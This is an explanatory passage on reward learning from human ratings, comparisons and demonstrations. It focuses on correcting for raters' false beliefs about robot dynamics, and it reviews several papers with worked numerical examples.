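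One experiment tested whether the method could recover a reward from simulated users on a seven-by-seven grid who were wrong about what the four buttons did. A user might press "left" expecting to move down, for example. A standard method failed to learn what the users wanted when it assumed they understood the buttons, but it learned accurate rewards when given the estimates of their beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

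The test with real people checked only the beliefs. Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and their play best fit a slower version of the game. The program used that slower version to work out where a player was trying to go, then fired whichever thruster would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

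The players seem to have shared the false belief, if it was one. To help each player, the program used an estimate from earlier players' games, and that player's own games later gave the same estimate. A developer might therefore need to estimate beliefs only once for a group of similar raters.

But someone who understands the physics and reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental capacity to plan with them. Slow reactions would not affect how a person judges a recording, so a developer who estimates raters' beliefs from how they steer a robot could correct for a mistake that they don't make when rating. Comparisons with stated goals are a safer source for estimating those beliefs.

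### Finding values and beliefs together

A developer can't always give raters a task with a known goal. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to infer raters' values and beliefs from their ratings of a robot's behaviour. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it can't grip hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the room, although it did the best it could.

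Their method assumes that raters imagine what a good robot would do, given their values and beliefs, and compare the real robot with that. If $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the imagined robot would take the real robot's $i$-th action, the expected rating for $n$ actions is

$$\text{rating} = \text{top rating} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

On a five-point scale, three actions with probabilities of 0.9 each would get a rating of 4.5. If one had a probability of 0.1 instead, the rating would fall to about 2.2.

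The program starts with a range of possible values and a range of possible beliefs. It draws samples from both, calculates the ratings each sample predicts, and shifts the ranges towards samples that match the real ratings. It repeats this until the ranges settle.

In one simulation, a robot moved around a grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another, and the simulated rater believed that the "up" and "down" buttons were swapped. Methods that assumed the rater understood the buttons learned the opposite of what the rater wanted. When the reward was above the robot and the robot pressed "up", the rater thought it was the wrong button and gave the robot a low rating. A learner that doesn't account for this false belief infers that the rater dislikes what is above the robot. The distance between the learned and true rewards was 12.2 for the full method and 26.7 for a version that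 assumed the rater's beliefs were correct.

The simulated rater judges each button press and learns nothing from what happens next. A person who saw the robot press "up" and move up would probably notice their mistake. The result is more relevant to beliefs that watching a clip wouldn't correct, such as a belief about how often the robot slips, if it doesn't slip in that clip.

Gong and Zhang also tried the method on people, using a task in which a robot fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but then it may spill the coffee. They recruited 20 online raters to judge a humanoid robot and 20 to judge a mobile one. Both robots performed the same seven demonstrations. They removed people who answered too quickly or failed a check, which left 12 raters in each group.

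Before the demonstrations, they asked each person two questions, answered on a five-point scale:

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the mobile robot, although the researchers had made it less likely. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The full method inferred both the false belief and the preference from the ratings alone. The version that ignored false beliefs inferred that people cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

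This is the most direct evidence from real raters that ignoring beliefs can reverse an inferred preference, but it is limited. The reversal was in which of two groups cared more. Each group had only 12 people, and the researchers checked the reversal against a single question. Each person also gave only seven ratings, which is few for estimating both values and beliefs, so the program's starting assumptions may have strongly affected the result.

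### Writing beliefs as features

Lang and Forré assume that people judge a behaviour by a handful of features. Let $\lambda$ be a list of how strongly each feature is really present in a clip, $\varepsilon$ a list of how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $R$ a list of how much the rater values each one. Then

$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda, R \rangle, \qquad \text{rater's judgment} = \langle \varepsilon, R \rangle$$

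The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. The learner is given $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and the judgments, and has to find $R$ or at least the true value of every clip.

Suppose the features are "the robot grasped the ball" and "the robot knocked something over". A rater gives 5 points for a grasp and takes off 3 for knocking something over, so $R = (5, -3)$, but the learner doesn't know this. It sees scores for two clips:

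| Clip | What happened, $\lambda$ | What the rater believed, $\varepsilon$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand stops in front of the ball | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| The hand grasps the ball and visibly knocks over a cup | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The rater misread the clip of the hand in front of the ball, but their score for it still shows that they value a grasp at 5. In the other clip, a grasp and a knocked-over cup together score 2, so knocking over the cup must count for −3. The learner now has the rater's values and can correctly score the first clip at 0.

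Two other clips leave the values ambiguous:

| Clip | What happened, $\lambda$ | What the rater believed, $\varepsilon$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball and knocks over a cup hidden behind the arm | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| The hand grasps the ball cleanly | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |

Both scores show that a grasp is worth 5, but neither gives any information about the value of knocking things over. The values $(5, -3)$ and $(5, 3)$ fit equally well, so the true value of the clip with the hidden cup could be 2 or 8. More clips with hidden cups would not settle which is right, but a single clip in which the rater can see something knocked over would.

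Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true values if the true features of every possible clip are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed they saw in the rated clips. With the first two clips, for instance, knocking something over without a grasp is $(0, 1) = (1, 1) - (1, 0)$, so its value is the same combination of the scores, $2 - 5 = -3$. With the other two clips, every belief is $(1, 0)$, and no multiple of that gives $(0, 1)$. The condition is also necessary if the developer knows nothing about the rater's values beforehand.

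The rater must also believe that the features vary separately. If a rater believes that the robot knocks something over every time it grasps the ball, we can infer from the scores only the sum of the values the rater places on the two events.

Lang and Forré illustrate the ambiguity with a person who reviews computer code. If the reviewer misses the only security flaw in the samples, the learner can't rule out that the reviewer likes security flaws. Adding one sample in which the reviewer notices the flaw solves this, even though they still misread the other sample. For a robot, the developer should make sure raters clearly see each kind of event at least a few times, perhaps from a second camera.

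A learner gets less information from comparisons than from scores, because anything the rater believes is in both clips cancels out. If the rater only compares the first two clips above, the learner can infer that knocking over the cup lowers the score by 3 points, but it learns nothing about the value of a grasp. To learn that, it also needs a comparison with a clip in which the rater sees no grasp. Lang and Forré extend their results to comparisons only in a special case.

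The biggest practical obstacle is that nobody can list a rater's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a more general model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and judgments that the exact one can. For example, a developer who is unsure whether raters mind a broken glass more than a spilled cup can treat them as separate features, but the learner then needs more varied clips to tell the features apart.

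They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features. To imitate a rater's beliefs, the developer would instruct the model to think about a clip as a typical human evaluator would. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model may write what a person would say while its internal activity still reflects its own knowledge. They did not test the idea on people or on an AI model.

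### Odd goals or false beliefs

Each of these methods depends on assumptions that the raters' answers can't confirm. In the earlier example, the risky move seemed worth 8 points to raters, and the learner could not tell whether they misjudged the odds or had unusual goals. If they value success at $S$ and failure at $F$, their answers establish only that

$$(1-q)S + qF = 8$$

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the much broader result that any behaviour fits any goals, given a suitable "planner". A planner is whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including their beliefs and biases. A person who always picks clips with a clean grasp may like clean grasps and choose well, dislike them and always choose the clip they like least, or have no preferences and choose out of habit. Watching the person in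 more situations doesn't help, because the result holds even for a learner that can predict everything they do.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't work here. Describing a person as having the opposite goals and acting against them takes hardly any more information than describing them as we normally would. Some absurd explanations, such as the one in which the person has no preferences, are probably simpler than the sensible one.

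Gong and Zhang reply that their method avoids the most extreme version of this problem because it fixes in advance how raters turn values and beliefs into ratings. This excludes raters who give high ratings to what they dislike. They concede that more than one combination of values and beliefs can still fit the ratings, and they narrow the choice by assuming a particular statistical form for the answer.

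A developer can do something similar by stating the assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. For a robot waiter, one such assumption might be that customers don't want it to fall. Predictions that raters made before labelling also help. If the raters predicted one failure in ten and the developer is confident that they value failure at −10, the equation becomes $0.9S - 1 = 8$ and success must be worth 10. This still assumes that the raters answered honestly and used the same belief when they compared the clips.

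### When the correction is wrong

A correction based on the wrong beliefs can be worse than no correction. Suppose the rater in the grasping example was not fooled and gave the clip of the hand in front of the ball a score of 0. A learner that wrongly assumes the rater saw a grasp infers that grasps are worth nothing. The clip with the visible accident still scored 2, so the learner attributes those points to knocking over the cup. A robot trained on these values would ignore the ball and knock over cups. Without any correction, the two scores would have left the values ambiguous rather than reversed.

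Errors in a belief model don't always matter this much. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulations that include people who underestimate how often a move goes wrong. The error in the learned reward was closely related to how far the assumed model's behaviour differed from the person's, and it was small when that difference was small. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst-case results. It also suggests that developers can check a corrected model by setting aside some of the raters' answers and seeing how well the model predicts them. Poor predictions show that the model is wrong, but a model that predicts well could still be wrong, since a false belief and an odd goal may predict the same answers.

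More data doesn't remove this kind of error either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies settings where part of the situation is hidden and beliefs about it must come from an imperfect model of the dynamics. It proves an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Another is proportional to the error in the beliefs and remains as long as they are wrong.

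### What else the person could have done

When a person corrects or demonstrates a movement, the learner also has to guess what other movements that person could have chosen. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of a person with limited control of a joystick who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. Even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that they wanted the coffee spilled.

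Someone who corrects a robot's path may be similarly limited without any physical difficulty. A lay rater who doesn't know that the arm can bend around a box will draw a detour. If the learner models the rater as having considered every path the arm can follow, it will infer that the rater likes detours.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's options learns the wrong reward, whereas one that underestimates them learns nothing. If the robot thinks the person had no alternative, their choice carries no information, but it doesn't mislead the robot either. They therefore recommend that robots compare the person's movement only with similar or simpler ones, such as noisier versions of the same movement. They report that this worked better than existing methods in simulations and in a user study.

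Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because people try to show the robot good examples. Suppose a user can tilt a cup or turn it over completely, and strongly prefers tilting it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that such a user has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

Simulations in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) make the advice to underestimate a person's options look less safe. When the learner assumed too few options but still included the best one, it tended to become overconfident. When it assumed too many and the person could choose the best one, it tended to be underconfident. This is the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies. The results may differ because the proof assumes that people always choose their best option, while the simulated learner allowed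 for mistakes. Neither error made much difference to average performance in these cases.

The worst results came when the learner assumed the person had good options that they lacked and also left out some that they did have. The person's choice could then look like the worst one available, and the learner inferred that they wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted. The average loss in performance was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner only added options, including one better than any the person had.

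Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the options are the two clips on the screen. That is a good reason to prefer comparisons when raters don't know what a robot's body can do, although raters can still misjudge the clips.

### A noise level for each type of feedback

The formulas for comparisons contain a scale factor, $\alpha$, for how consistently a person chooses the better option. Developers often set it to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that developers should estimate it separately for each type, because steering a robot through a task may be much harder than choosing between two clips.

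Setting the factor too high makes the learner give mistakes too much weight. Suppose a person picks a clip that is 3 points worse by their own values, and the learner is deciding between those values and their exact opposite. With a factor of 1, this one choice counts 20 to 1 in favour of the opposite values. With a factor of 0.25, it counts only about 2 to 1, and a few good answers can outweigh it. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating the factor did much more harm than underestimating it, so a developer who is unsure should choose a low value.

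To estimate the factor, they gave simulated people four known goals and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Learning with the estimated factors worked almost as well as learning with the true ones. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people acted consistently, but less informative when they made many mistakes.

They report that estimated factors also helped in a user study and when simulated people had systematic biases such as short-sightedness. But a noise level can't represent a false belief. If raters nearly always choose the risky move when the safe one is better, the best-fitting factor for those answers is zero, so the learner ignores them. This stops the learner from inferring the opposite of what raters want, but it also loses the information those answers contain about the raters' values.

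A developer can estimate both the noise and the belief from the same calibration questions if the stakes vary. Suppose failure costs 10, and raters choose the risky move 73% of the time for a prize of 10 and 98% of the time for a prize of 20. A believed failure rate of 0.4 and a factor of 0.5 fit both figures. Either figure alone would fit many combinations of belief and noise. For instance, a believed failure rate of 0.45 and a factor of 1 would also fit the 73%.

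### Tests on people in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has strengthened the case for these methods but has not shown that they work on real raters. Lang and Forré's paper and the proof about inexact dynamics are theoretical. Shaheen and colleagues found experimental evidence that people's beliefs affect their feedback, as the methods assume, but did not test a way of correcting for those beliefs.

Their data, which they have made public in anonymised form, would be well suited to such a test. All the participants had the same goal, to fetch the cookie without falling into a hole, but they received different messages about how slippery the ground was. An ordinary learner would probably conclude that people who read the warning dislike holes more, while one that corrects for beliefs should find that both groups dislike them about equally. Any remaining difference would mean that the correction had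 missed part of the message's effect.

A stronger test would use a real robot. The developer could tell one random group of raters how often it slips and leave another group uninformed, then apply the correction only to the uninformed group's answers. Because the groups are random, they should want much the same things on average. If the correction works, a robot trained on the corrected answers should therefore behave like one trained on the informed group's answers. If explaining the robot to raters is cheaper and works just as well, the developer doesn't need the correction.
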